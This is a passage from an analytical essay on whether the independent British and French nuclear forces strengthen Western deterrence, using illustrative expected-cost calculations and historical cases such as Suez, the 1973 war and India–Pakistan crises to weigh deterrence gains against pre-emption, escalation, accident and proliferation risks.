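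The claim became weaker once Britain relied on submarines. Limited intelligence, limited accuracy and a small number of weapons pushed Britain towards attacking cities. Davis reports that NATO's Cold War list contained more than 18,500 targets, while Britain's national list, based on the Moscow Criterion, was much smaller. American missiles could already reach Moscow, so the national plan added few targets that the alliance could not already strike. Regional targeting in this period therefore largely meant an independent decision to retaliate. Britain could choose when to strike, and whether to strike at all if Washington refused.

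### A worked example

The complication effect can be expressed as a formula. An attacker's expected cost is

expected cost = (a × A) + (b × B)

where a is the probability that the United States retaliates and A the damage it would do. The damage that Britain could do is B, and b is the probability that Britain retaliates when the United States does not. The formula leaves out British damage in a war that America has joined, on the assumption that it would add almost nothing to the devastation. All the probabilities are the attacker's estimates. Whether they are accurate does not matter until the war starts.

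Suppose, purely for illustration, that the attacker expects to gain 100 units from conquering western Europe. It would lose 1,000 units from American retaliation and 300 from British retaliation. It puts the probability of American retaliation at 8 per cent and that of British retaliation at 10 per cent. The table shows the results for different relationships between the two governments.

| Attacker's belief | Calculation | Expected cost | Does an attack pay? |
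|---|---|---|---|
| Only America might retaliate | 0.08 × 1,000 | 80 | Yes |
| Britain decides independently | 80 + (0.92 × 0.10 × 300) | 107.6 | No |
| Britain almost always does what America does | 80 + (0.02 × 300) | 86 | Yes |
| Britain decides independently, but American resolve falls to 4 per cent | 40 + (0.96 × 0.10 × 300) | 68.8 | Yes |

Neither threat alone would deter the attacker. American retaliation carries an expected loss of 80 and British retaliation an expected loss of 30, both below the gain of 100. When the two governments decide independently, the British threat adds 27.6 to the American 80, and the total of 107.6 exceeds the gain. Two doubtful threats can therefore deter an attack together, even though each government would probably stay out of the war.

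In the third row, Britain fires in 10 cases out of 100, as in the second, but the United States also fires in eight of them, so only two add to the attacker's expected losses. Britain would have to fire alone in about seven cases out of 100 for the attack to no longer be worthwhile. Soviet leaders therefore had to believe that Britain might fire when the United States had decided not to, not just that Britain was tough in general.

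Davis considers it inconceivable that Britain would use Trident over American opposition. An attacker that agreed with him would put its expected loss much closer to 86 than to 107.6. But American inaction need not mean opposition, since a president might be undecided, out of contact, or privately willing to let an ally act. Joint planning could also lead Moscow to expect the two governments to make the same decision, so the close cooperation that makes the British force more effective might reduce the value of its independence.

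The size of the second force matters as well. With independent decisions, British retaliation has to inflict at least 217 units of damage on the attacker before the total reaches 100. If missile defences halved the expected damage from 300 to 150, the total would be 93.8 and the attacker would again expect to gain from attacking. The Ministry of Defence had a reason to think that damage from British retaliation alone might weigh heavily. Like Duff's group, it asked whether the Soviet Union would be left critically handicapped against "a relatively unscathed United States". Losing ten cities would be a greater strategic handicap for Moscow if its main rival had stayed out of the war and lost none.

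In this example, American resolve affects the result most because American retaliation would do much more damage than British retaliation. If the United States became less willing to retaliate because Britain had its own force, the probability of American retaliation would have to fall only from 8 to about 7.2 per cent for the attack to become worthwhile again. If it fell below about 5.2 per cent, the attacker would face less expected damage than if the British force had never existed.

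That resolve might weaken in several ways. The prospect of an allied strike on Moscow might make a president warier of intervening, as McNamara's argument implied. Congress might decide that Europeans with their own nuclear weapons could look after themselves. Each government might also wait for the other to take the risk, since each would benefit if the other stopped the attack. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. A person who might act at once if nobody else could help may hold back when someone else can, hoping that the other person will do it.

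A British force could also make American retaliation more likely. If Washington expected a British strike to drag it into the war anyway, it might act earlier to keep control of events. If the attacker's estimate of the chance of American retaliation rose from 8 to 10 per cent, its expected loss would rise to 127. De Gaulle hoped for something like this when he argued that French nuclear use could trigger American intervention. But an ally that tried to exploit this possibility might instead persuade Congress to end the guarantee, so it is unsafe to assume that the change would be favourable.

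The range of cases in which a second threat matters can be narrow. With these probabilities, the British force changes the decision only if the attacker's gain is between 80 and 107.6. Below 80 the American threat is already sufficient, and above 107.6 both threats together are too weak. France could widen the range. If it had a force as damaging as Britain's, decided independently and also had a 10 per cent chance of retaliating, the attacker's expected loss would rise by another 24.8 to about 132. France would add slightly less than Britain because its retaliation would matter only if neither of the others had retaliated. If Paris and London decided together, France would add even less.

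### Deterring Moscow and reassuring allies

Healey remarked that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians. That holds only if the attacker's loss is more than 20 times its gain. In the example the loss is only ten times the gain, so deterrence requires a 10 per cent chance. If Healey's ratio was closer to the truth, the American threat was already sufficient at 8 per cent and the second centre did not change Moscow's decision. This is hard to reconcile with his other claim, that more than one centre of decision increased deterrence "enormously". Greatly strengthening a threat that already works may be useful insurance, but it prevents no additional attack while conditions stay the same.

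Two doubtful threats also fall far short of the 95 per cent that Healey thought Europeans needed. In the example, an independent British decision raises the probability that at least one government retaliates from 8 to 17.2 per cent. That increase might matter a good deal to Soviet leaders, who had to fear even a small chance of disaster, but it would hardly reassure a West German who wanted near-certainty.

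Hoell nevertheless counts hedging among the benefits of a second centre, because a state with its own nuclear force is insured against abandonment by its protector. He expects this to reduce the allies' anxiety and so the pressure on the guarantor to make costly and possibly provocative displays of commitment. The Ministry of Defence also spoke of insurance, arguing that the consequences of nuclear war were so immense that even a remote possibility justified some protection. A missile submarine force takes many years to build, so a government cannot wait for the guarantee to fail before starting.

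The owner of the force benefits most from this insurance. Franklin Miller, a former White House official, argued in 2010 that a Russian leadership might doubt American protection of Britain, but would understand that an attack on a nuclear-armed Britain could not go unanswered. His argument, which Davis quotes, concerned an attack on the United Kingdom, so it gives Poles and Germans no reason to expect British retaliation on their behalf. If Gallois was right about guarantees, they would doubt London or Paris much as they doubt Washington, although Britain and France have more at stake in a European war than the United States does.

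Another weakness Hoell identifies is that a government may design its force assuming that a larger ally will cover the gaps, then find that it lacks the weapons or protection to operate alone. A force works as insurance only if the government plans for its ally's absence. British officials accepted this in principle when they required a force that was effective without American help, but Hoell notes that they still planned it knowing they were under the American nuclear umbrella.

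### Could uncertainty tempt a gambler?

In the 1979 debate, the Earl of Cork and Orrery, a Conservative peer, described the moment of deterrence as the point when an aggressor asks himself, "What exactly is the risk?" The complication effect adds to deterrence only if an aggressor who cannot answer holds back. Some leaders might instead take the uncertainty as a reason to hope for the best and go ahead.

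Even when Britain decides independently, the attacker in the example has an 82.8 per cent chance of conquering western Europe without any nuclear retaliation. A leader who plans only for the most likely outcome would attack whether or not Britain had nuclear weapons. The British force deters a leader who gives proper weight to unlikely disasters, which governments sometimes fail to do when they badly want something.

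Uncertainty about the probability itself adds less to deterrence than its supporters often suggest. Suppose the attacker cannot tell whether the chance of British retaliation is zero or 20 per cent and considers the two equally likely. The average chance is still 10 per cent and the expected cost still 107.6, so an attacker that weighs average costs is no more deterred by the uncertainty. A very cautious attacker might plan for 20 per cent, which raises the expected cost to 135.2, while a risk-taking one might assume zero, which lowers it to 80. Being "harder to predict", in the ministry's phrase, therefore helps to deter cautious leaders. The claim that Britain makes retaliation more probable applies more widely.

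The gambler who ignores the British threat is no more tempted to attack than if Britain had no nuclear weapons, because he still faces the American threat. Uncertainty makes an attack more attractive only if it weakens something that previously deterred him. He might take the British and French forces as proof that Europeans themselves expect the United States to stand aside. His estimate of American resolve would then fall even if the president's intentions had not changed. Public disagreements could have a similar effect, because a hopeful attacker can find more signs of hesitation in two or three governments than in one.

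Leaders who expect to lose by doing nothing are especially hard to deter. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that people often prefer a gamble to a certain loss, even when the gamble is worse on average. Their evidence came from questions about modest sums of money, so the finding may not apply directly to nuclear decisions. But even a leader without this preference has more to gain from war if peace looks disastrous. If Soviet leaders expected to lose 60 units by keeping the peace, perhaps because their control of eastern Europe was collapsing, attacking would be worth 160 to them, so an expected loss of 107.6 from attacking would not deter them.

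This is a particular difficulty for the Ministry of Defence's argument. In 1980 the ministry imagined a Soviet leadership that was under severe internal or external pressure and had misjudged American intentions. A second doubtful threat would be most useful against such leaders, because they might still fear the British after writing off the Americans. But they would also be most inclined to dismiss an unlikely reply or to accept a high risk. The effect of a British force would depend on how desperate they were, which the ministry could not have known in advance.

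To deter, a doubtful threat must also be plausible given the stakes. In April 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, although Britain had nuclear weapons and Argentina did not. The invasion suggests that the Argentine junta gave little weight to the risk of nuclear retaliation over islands with about 1,800 inhabitants. Britain's independent decision centre did not create enough uncertainty to deter the junta, because hardly anyone could imagine a prime minister using nuclear weapons over the islands.

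British governments have tried to limit attackers' wishful thinking by being vague about some things and clear about others. Davis quotes a defence ministry statement that Britain keeps its options open on when, how and on what scale it might use nuclear weapons, but that the extreme circumstances in which it might do so include the defence of NATO allies. An attacker can exploit doubt about whether Britain would defend its allies more easily than doubt about how it would defend them.

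## The added dangers: pre-emption, forced escalation, accident and proliferation

Even if the British and French forces make an attacker more cautious, they may create dangers that would not exist if the United States were the alliance's only nuclear power. An opponent might destroy a small force early to prevent its use. An ally might use its own weapons to pull the United States into a nuclear war. Every additional nuclear government can suffer an accident or act on a false alarm, and its example may encourage other countries to build weapons. These four dangers have different remedies. Submarines, for example, largely prevent pre-emption but do not stop an ally from escalating a war.

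### Pre-emption and survival

McNamara warned in 1962 that a weak national force would invite a pre-emptive strike if a major opponent thought its owner was likely to use it independently. The opponent would also have to believe that striking first would destroy most of the force.

Suppose that in a crisis Soviet leaders see a 30 per cent chance that Britain will fire, and that a full British strike would inflict 300 units of damage. If they wait, their expected loss is 90. If Britain relies on bombers and a surprise attack would destroy 90 per cent of them, the surviving aircraft could inflict only 30 units, even if they were certain to retaliate, so striking first looks better than waiting. But if Britain relies on a submarine that Soviet forces have only a 20 per cent chance of finding, striking first leaves an 80 per cent chance of full retaliation and an expected loss of 240. These figures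 are invented and leave out American retaliation, which would make attacking either force more dangerous.

In 1962 Britain relied on bombers at airfields known to Soviet planners. The air force planned to scatter the bombers in a crisis and get them airborne within minutes of a warning. France's Mirage IV bombers, which numbered 62 by 1968 according to Hoell, were also vulnerable on the ground. Aircraft on the ground are still vulnerable today. In June 2025 Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable bombers at several Russian airfields with small drones smuggled into the country on lorries.

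The British and French submarines met most of McNamara's objection, because an attack on ports and airfields would not stop the boats at sea from retaliating. Submarines also reduce the pressure to act quickly. A government with exposed bombers may have to launch them on a warning that turns out to be false, whereas one with a hidden submarine can wait.

McNamara's charges that small nuclear forces lack credibility and that they invite pre-emption are also in tension, because an opponent who doubts that a small force would be used has little reason to pre-empt it. Both charges can hold only if the opponent's opinion changes, for instance if Soviet leaders dismissed the British threat in peacetime but began to fear it during a war. At Athens McNamara also suggested that a weak force might "deter its owner from standing firm under pressure", since its government might make concessions in a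 crisis for fear of losing the force to a surprise attack.

No state is known to have launched a disarming first strike against a nuclear-armed opponent. Soviet officials came close to considering one in 1969, when they asked how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities, but did not go ahead. Attacks on countries still trying to build a bomb are more common. Fuhrmann's publisher counted more than ten such military strikes in introducing his *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and both Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. A new decision centre would be most exposed to attack in the years before it had a hidden force, a stage Britain and France passed long ago.

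Supporters of second centres also argue that several forces are harder to destroy than one. Hoell calls this the survivability effect and expects an attacker to need more warheads and more intelligence for each additional force. If an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of destroying each force, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying both of two forces is 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2), and its chance of destroying all of three is 0.8 per cent.

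The British and French forces share some weaknesses, so their chances of survival are not fully independent. Both countries rely on submarines, and a new detection method could expose both fleets at once. If half of each force's 20 per cent risk came from such a breakthrough, the chance of losing both would be about 11 per cent. British and American submarines also carry the same type of missile, so an undiscovered fault could disable both. But an attacker has a limited number of vessels and aircraft to hunt submarines, and those following a French boat cannot search for a British one. The attacker would also have to strike both almost simultaneously, because an attack on one would alert the other.

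The British force probably made only a small difference to the survivability of the alliance's nuclear forces as a whole. The United States had 41 missile submarines by the late 1960s, and the Soviet Union had very little chance of destroying them all. If that chance was 1 per cent, adding a British force with a 20 per cent risk of destruction would have reduced the chance of losing everything to 0.2 per cent. But the British force mattered most if Washington held back, and in that case the relevant risk was the British force's own 20 per cent.

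A second British submarine on patrol could have reduced that risk to 4 per cent without involving another government. The Duff-Mason report considered two boats on patrol desirable to give high assurance of survival. Quinlan recalled that there were often two at sea, although planners assumed only one. France kept three on continuous patrol from 1983. The need for forces that survive therefore supports adding submarines at least as strongly as it supports adding independent decision centres.

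### The trigger strategy

Charles de Gaulle also saw the French force as a way to bring the United States into a war. In a passage that Hoell quotes, he argued that the alliance did not oblige Washington to help France immediately with all its weapons. He concluded that France needed its own atomic force, which he compared to an engine's "starter". Others in French politics rejected the idea, including Michel Debré, his first prime minister.

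Suppose Soviet armies are advancing through West Germany and the American president refuses to use nuclear weapons. France then fires a few short-range nuclear missiles at the invaders. Soviet leaders may stop, retaliate against France alone, or attack nuclear forces across western Europe before anyone else can fire. The widest attack would kill many American troops and draw the president into the nuclear war he tried to avoid. A president who expects this might fire earlier, while the United States can still choose the targets.

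From 1974 France had Pluton nuclear missiles, which had a range of 120 kilometres. From 1976 French leaders described the use of such weapons as a single warning shot, after which France would threaten Soviet cities. They rejected a prolonged nuclear battle because it would soon reach French territory. General Paul Arnaud de Foïard argued in 1980 that a warning shot would have little effect if the Soviet army had already overrun three-quarters of western Europe. France therefore had a reason to fire early and far forward. Pluton's range was so short that missiles fired from eastern France would have landed in West Germany, so the policy alarmed the Germans as well as the Americans.

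The trigger strategy is easy to confuse with other uses of a small force.

| Strategy | What the small power does | What has to happen for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Keeps a force in case its guarantor stays out | The force must deter or retaliate without help |
| Trigger strategy | Fires openly, or threatens to, during a war | The guarantor must join the war or the attacker must fear that it will |
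| Catalytic posture | Hints at or threatens nuclear use in a crisis | A more powerful state must intervene, often through diplomacy or arms supplies |
| Unattributed strike | Fires in secret | Two larger powers must blame each other |

Around 1960, strategists called a war that a third country starts between the superpowers without revealing itself a "catalytic war". The remedy is to identify the source of an attack quickly and keep the superpowers in contact, which the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow made easier. These measures do not stop an ally that fires openly. The ruse that Lord Carver condemned, passing off British missiles as American ones, combines the trigger strategy with an unattributed strike.

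A guarantor can object that an ally's independent nuclear force makes the guarantor more likely to be drawn into a nuclear war. Suppose again that after a Soviet attack there is an 8 per cent chance that the United States retaliates, and a 10 per cent chance that an ally does so independently. Suppose also that half of the ally's lone strikes would draw the United States into the nuclear war. The total chance of American involvement is then 0.08 + (0.92 × 0.10 × 0.5), or 12.6 per cent, compared with 8 per cent without the ally's force.

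The trigger raises the chance of American retaliation by 4.6 percentage points, which would reassure a West German who doubts the American guarantee. An American president would object that in those added cases the United States enters a nuclear war after deciding not to. The trigger also strengthens deterrence by raising the Soviet Union's expected loss from 107.6 units of damage to about 140, if American retaliation would do 1,000 units and the ally's alone 300.

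The improvement lasts only while the guarantor accepts the added risk. A president who fears being drawn into a nuclear war, the motive Kissinger identified in 1963, can demand a veto, withdraw troops so that fewer Americans are in danger, or warn Moscow that the United States will not follow an ally's first strike. Each response makes the trigger less likely to work, and the last two also weaken the original guarantee.

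The ally has its own reasons for restraint, since it would probably suffer first if Moscow retaliated. It could avoid much of the conflict with Washington by treating its force as a hedge and promising to consult before firing. But its force could still draw the United States into the war, because Soviet leaders might retaliate against American forces even if Britain fired only to defend itself.

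### Israel, Pakistan and South Africa

*Posturing for Peace?* (Narang, 2010) distinguishes three postures that regional nuclear powers have adopted. Under assured retaliation, a state threatens to answer a nuclear attack. Under asymmetric escalation, it threatens to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack. Under a catalytic posture, it mainly wants to bring in a more powerful protector. Narang's later book, as summarised by the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2015), classed the early strategies of Israel, Pakistan and South Africa as catalytic. Narang put France under asymmetric escalation, so de Gaulle's remark about a starter does not by itself show that France built its force chiefly as a trigger.

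On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and within a day they had taken substantial ground. Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, feared for the country's existence. According to a popular story, Israel readied its nuclear missiles to force the United States to send more help. Colby, Cohen and colleagues (2013) tested this story in *The Israeli "Nuclear Alert" of 1973*, using American archives and interviews with participants. They concluded that Israel probably took some steps to ready its nuclear forces, but as a precaution rather than a signal. American officials very likely saw reports of this activity, but it did not significantly affect their decisions.

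Dayan probably also suggested preparing for a possible demonstration of a nuclear weapon, and Prime Minister Golda Meir and her colleagues turned him down. *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, is more sceptical and argues that Israel did not manipulate its arsenal or arm its Jericho missiles with nuclear warheads. On either account, the popular story is a poor example of a successful trigger. However, Colby and colleagues also found that American leaders already understood that Israel might use nuclear weapons as a last resort. That knowledge could have influenced Washington without an Israeli signal, so the effect of a catalytic posture is difficult to prove or rule out.

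Pakistan offers better evidence. According to Narang, it moved from a catalytic posture to asymmetric escalation in 1998, the year it tested nuclear weapons. But Yusuf and Zeb's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (2026), which studies five crises between India and Pakistan since 2001, finds that Pakistani leaders continued to look to Washington. During the stand-off of 2001 and 2002, India mobilised nearly 800,000 troops after an attack on its parliament. Pakistan's most important audience was the United States, ahead of India and the Pakistani public. Pakistani officials refused to rule out first use, and in late May 2002 Pakistan tested three types of nuclear-capable missile within four days.

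The United States pressed both sides to back down. India called off its planned attacks, and Pakistan took some action against militants. Yusuf and Zeb think the nuclear references kept US officials worried, but they found no public evidence that Pakistan had begun preparing weapons for use. They call much of the signalling "noise". Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, so he knows its crisis diplomacy first-hand but also has a reason to present it as responsible.

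Pakistan also had non-nuclear leverage. It had offered the United States air bases and a supply route for the war in Afghanistan, and a war with India would have put both at risk. Mediation was a small commitment for the Americans, whereas de Gaulle's starter would have required an American president to risk the destruction of American cities. Pakistan's success in obtaining mediation is therefore weak evidence about whether a French strike would have brought the United States into a nuclear war.

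South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Its leaders planned to reveal the weapons in stages if the country faced defeat, hoping that Western governments would step in to prevent their use. No crisis ever tested the plan. Narang's book treated South Africa as having a reliable patron, while conceding that the chance of American intervention might have been only slightly above zero. The political scientist Andrew Coe, reviewing the book in McAllister, Coe and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17* (2015), objected that by this standard almost any country could claim a reliable patron.

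Coe was also convinced by the evidence that Israel's catalytic posture had failed to deter serious attacks. An attacker with limited aims, like Egypt in 1973, can expect the defender to use nuclear weapons only if its own survival is threatened. The three countries' experience suggests that hints of nuclear use can speed up mediation a patron already wants. None of the three countries is an example of a small nuclear power pulling a reluctant guarantor into a nuclear war.

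### Accidents with one centre and with three

A nuclear accident could begin with a crew mishandling a warhead, an officer firing without orders, or a government responding to a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that each decision centre has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of accidental or mistaken nuclear use. Over forty years, the chance of at least one such event would be about 3.9 per cent with one centre (1 − 0.999^40) and 11.3 per cent with three (1 − 0.999^120).

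Two additional centres raise the annual accident risk by about 0.2 percentage points. If an accident and a deliberate attack would do equal harm, the annual chance of deliberate attack must fall by the same amount to compensate.

| Annual chance of deliberate attack with one centre | Chance needed with three centres to keep total risk the same | Required reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 1.8 per cent | One-tenth |
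| 1 per cent | 0.8 per cent | One-fifth |
| 0.5 per cent | 0.3 per cent | Two-fifths |
| 0.2 per cent | About zero | Almost all |

Additional centres are therefore easiest to justify when the danger of deliberate attack is high. In this example, if the American guarantee already keeps that danger below 0.2 per cent a year, no improvement in deterrence can make up for the added risk of accidents.

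The result changes if the two kinds of disaster differ in scale. An accident with a single warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people, but a deliberate attack on NATO could lead to a war that killed many millions. If an attack would do ten times as much harm as an accident, the annual chance of attack has to fall by only 0.02 percentage points, for instance from 1 to 0.98 per cent. This adjustment would be too generous if an accident, especially one during a crisis, was likely to start a general war.

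The centres probably also differ in the risk they run. During the Cold War the United States had thousands of weapons at sites around the world and kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air. Britain's one patrolling submarine is now normally at several days' notice to fire. If the American risk were 0.1 per cent a year and the British and French risks 0.01 per cent each, the total risk over forty years would be 4.7 per cent instead of 11.3. The number of weapons, their readiness and the procedures for firing them affect the risk more than the number of governments does.

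Nobody knows the real risk of accidental nuclear use. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) noted that scholars had given the probability of nuclear war little attention, despite its importance for policy. Britain's record gives limited guidance, because a fairly safe force and one ten times as dangerous could both have gone seventy years without accidental use. If Britain's annual risk had been 0.1 per cent, it would have had a 93 per cent chance of avoiding such an event over that period. At 1 per cent, the chance would still have been about 50 per cent.

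A government that wants to be sure of retaliating may have to accept a greater risk of unauthorised use. British submarine crews do not need an electronic code from London to launch their missiles. A submarine can therefore retaliate after an attack has destroyed the government, but preventing an unauthorised launch depends on the need for several crew members to act together. Requiring a code would reduce the chance of an unauthorised launch, but it would also give an attacker more hope of preventing retaliation by killing the people who hold the codes.

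Separate control systems can stop a fault in one country's equipment from launching another country's weapons. If London and Washington also share warning data from independent sensors, one government can recognise the other's false alarm. But if both depend on the same radar, a single fault can mislead them at once. Governments can reduce this danger by requiring confirmation from a different type of sensor, for example by checking a radar that tracks a missile's flight against a satellite that detects the heat of its launch.

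False information is particularly dangerous during a war. In October 1973 American forces detected what appeared to be radiation from a Soviet freighter bound for Egypt. Foreign Policy (2019) judged the detector unreliable and the conclusion that the ship was carrying nuclear warheads almost certainly wrong. On 24 October, partly because of the radiation report, the United States put its nuclear forces on global alert for only the fourth time. With more decision centres, more governments could act on such a report, but more could also challenge it.

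The risk of accidental nuclear escalation also grows the longer a war lasts. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models this formally, with conventional forces affecting both the military balance and the length of a conflict. It finds that states may need larger conventional forces once they take the risk of accidental escalation into account. Paying for a nuclear force by reducing the army could therefore be harmful if it led to longer wars, with two or three nuclear arsenals on alert throughout.

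### Does one national force lead to another?

McNamara also claimed that even one additional national force encourages proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. In March 1963, President Kennedy said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 there were five declared nuclear powers. India had tested a device the year before, and Israel probably had weapons it did not acknowledge.

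Later forecasts were also wrong. Marisa (1984) reported that analysts expected 20 to 30 new nuclear states by the end of the century, although they acknowledged that many earlier predictions had been wrong. In 2026, nine states have nuclear weapons. The failed forecasts do not disprove McNamara's claim, because fear of proliferation led governments to act to prevent it. The United States offered protection to its allies, pressed several to stop their nuclear programmes, and helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

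The histories of Britain and France partly support his claim, although neither country simply copied an ally. According to Hoell, Clement Attlee's government decided to build a bomb in January 1947 in direct response to an American law that ended wartime nuclear cooperation. De Gaulle resented Britain's special access to American nuclear technology and in 1958 proposed a joint body to plan the use of nuclear weapons. Washington refused, and in November 1959 he announced an independent French force. But French governments had authorised work on a prototype weapon in 1956, before he returned to power, so exclusion from the Anglo-American partnership seems to have strengthened an existing French ambition.

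No other NATO member built nuclear weapons after France did. West Germany and Italy faced the same Soviet threat and knew that Britain and France had their own nuclear forces, but both relied on American protection. Sweden, which was outside NATO and had studied a bomb for years, abandoned the idea after France had acquired one. States seem to have been influenced more by their rivals' weapons than by their allies'. The Soviet Union built its bomb in response to the American one, India developed its weapons with China's arsenal in mind, and Pakistan responded to India.

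In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) compared potential nuclear powers by the level of threat they faced, their strength relative to their adversaries, and the protection they received from allies. Kincade argued that domestic decisions, including economic and political ones, explained restraint at least as well as efforts by supplier states to withhold technology. These explanations imply that the British and French forces would encourage proliferation mainly if they reduced confidence in American protection. They might discourage it if other Europeans believed that London or Paris would defend them.

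### Waltz and Sagan

The best-known debate about further proliferation is Sagan and Waltz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, first published in 1995. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that "the gradual spread of nuclear weapons is more to be welcomed than feared". He argued that even a small chance of retaliation will deter an attack because nuclear war is so destructive. In his view, leaders do not need to make elaborate calculations as long as they are sensitive to the harm they could suffer.

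Waltz accepted that a state might attack a rival that did not yet have a usable bomb. He thought this was unlikely to be worthwhile, because the attacker would have to bomb the country again whenever it rebuilt, or else occupy it. Once the rival had even a rudimentary arsenal, he argued, the danger of retaliation left no rational reason to attack.

Scott Sagan, the other contributor, replied that stable deterrence has three requirements. No state may launch a preventive war while its rival is building weapons, both sides need forces that can survive a first strike, and both must avoid accidental or unauthorised use. Waltz expected governments to meet these requirements because it was in their interest, but Sagan pointed out that large organisations often follow fixed routines and pursue their own narrow goals. He thought military officers were particularly likely to favour preventive war,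 since they tend to expect conflict, prefer offensive operations and leave the political aftermath to others.

Sagan found such problems in the United States, despite its professional armed forces and strong civilian control, and expected worse in countries where the military dominated the government. Britain and France are much more like the United States than like those countries, so by his theory they are among the safer additions. But he also recommended that nuclear states keep small arsenals and store the warheads away from the missiles. Britain and France could not follow this advice while keeping a missile submarine ready to retaliate.

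Waltz's argument supports second centres less than it appears to. If a remote chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker, the American guarantee may already be sufficient. Healey's remark about a 5 per cent chance implied the same.

Earlier warnings also applied mainly to other situations. Hoell quotes the American strategist Herman Kahn, who feared in 1961 that small nuclear powers would blackmail one another, suffer accidents, feel pressure to pre-empt and neglect their conventional forces. Kahn was describing small nuclear powers that might be enemies. Britain and France have little reason to threaten each other, but accidents and neglect of conventional forces remain dangers for both.

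### Counting pairs of states

In *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982) modelled the chance that a conflict between two states becomes nuclear. They assumed this could happen if only one side had nuclear weapons, but was unlikely if both did, because each would fear retaliation. In their model, the chance first rises as more states acquire the weapons, then falls, reaching zero when every state has them.

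Berkowitz (1985), in *Proliferation, Deterrence, and the Likelihood of Nuclear War*, argued that proliferation can raise or lower the likelihood of nuclear war, depending on how well nuclear powers deter one another. A group of ten states illustrates his point. With one nuclear state, there are nine unequal pairs, in which only one side has nuclear weapons. With five there are 25 unequal pairs, and with ten there are none. Let an unequal pair have a risk of 1, a pair of nuclear states a risk of s, and a pair without nuclear weapons no risk. If k of the ten states have nuclear weapons, the total risk is k(10 − k) + s × k(k − 1)/2.

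| Nuclear states out of ten | Perfect deterrence between them (s = 0) | One-fifth of the unequal risk (s = 0.2) | Half of the unequal risk (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 16 | 16.2 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 27 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 22.5 |

If deterrence between nuclear powers is perfect, arming every state removes the risk. If a pair of nuclear states is one-fifth as dangerous as a pair in which only one state is nuclear, a world with ten nuclear states is no safer than a world with one. If it is half as dangerous, the total risk with ten nuclear states is two and a half times the risk with one. Under all three assumptions, if states acquired weapons one after another, there would be a more dangerous period before all of them were armed.

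The count unrealistically treats every pair of states as equally hostile. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker supported selective proliferation, in which a state acquires nuclear weapons because it already faces a nuclear-armed adversary. Britain fits that description. Its bomb made its relationship with the Soviet Union more equal. It also created unequal pairs with many non-nuclear states, but Britain was unlikely to fight most of them.

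A count of pairs also cannot represent an alliance. West Germany had no nuclear weapons of its own, but an attack on it might have brought American, British or French retaliation. The count leaves out accidents and the possibility that one ally's strike draws in another. In *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, Cimbala (2017) similarly argued that standard deterrence theories omit important parts of the problem and that a world of several regional nuclear rivalries may become unmanageable.

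South Korea is the clearest current candidate for selective proliferation. It faces a nuclear-armed North Korea, and Hoell reports that fear of American abandonment has revived South Korean debate about a national bomb. Such a weapon would make the relationship between the two Koreas more equal, but North Korea might attack the programme before it was complete, and Japan might reconsider its own position on nuclear weapons. Roberts, in his preface to Hoell's study, sees a deterrence case for allowing one or a few allies to acquire nuclear weapons, but considers it highly debatable whether that could happen without setting off wider proliferation.

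## How Moscow has treated British and French forces

Whether the British and French forces justify these added dangers depends largely on what leaders in Moscow believe about those forces. The complication effect works only if they think that the force could do serious damage, that its government might fire when Washington would not, and that it might do so for an ally as well as for itself. British ministers can assert all of this without convincing anyone in Moscow. An army may benefit in war if its opponent underestimates it, but DGAP (2025), a German foreign policy institute, points out that being underestimated weakens deterrence.

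War plans and exercises are better evidence than speeches of what Moscow believes about British and French forces. Officers prepare them for their own use, whereas public statements are usually meant to influence an audience, such as Western voters or arms negotiators. Private assessments and military spending also show something about what leaders fear. But most of the secret plans historians have seen come from the archives of Moscow's former allies, and Soviet commanders told those allies little beyond their own part in a war.

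According to Hoell, Western assessments found that Soviet planners had to account for the British and French forces separately. His evidence is a 1974 memorandum from the British defence ministry and a 1980 speech by Francis Pym. Both are good evidence of what Britain wanted Moscow to believe, but neither draws on Soviet planning documents.

### The Suez threat of 1956

On 5 November 1956, as British and French paratroopers landed in Egypt to seize the Suez Canal, the Soviet prime minister, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to his British and French counterparts, Anthony Eden and Guy Mollet. He asked Eden what position Britain would be in if stronger states attacked it with modern weapons such as rockets, and he put a similar question to Mollet.

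Britain had only just deployed its first nuclear-armed bombers. According to a 2003 study for the US Defense Department, which Hoell quotes, they were too few and too short-ranged to deter Bulganin from making the threat. France had no nuclear weapons and received much the same letter, so Moscow does not seem to have treated Britain more gently for having the bomb.

Eden agreed to a ceasefire the next day. At least one French air force general serving at the time thought the Soviet threat was a large part of the reason. Most historians give more weight to the United States, which opposed the invasion and refused to support the pound while Britain's currency reserves were falling. But Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, believed the threat had worked.

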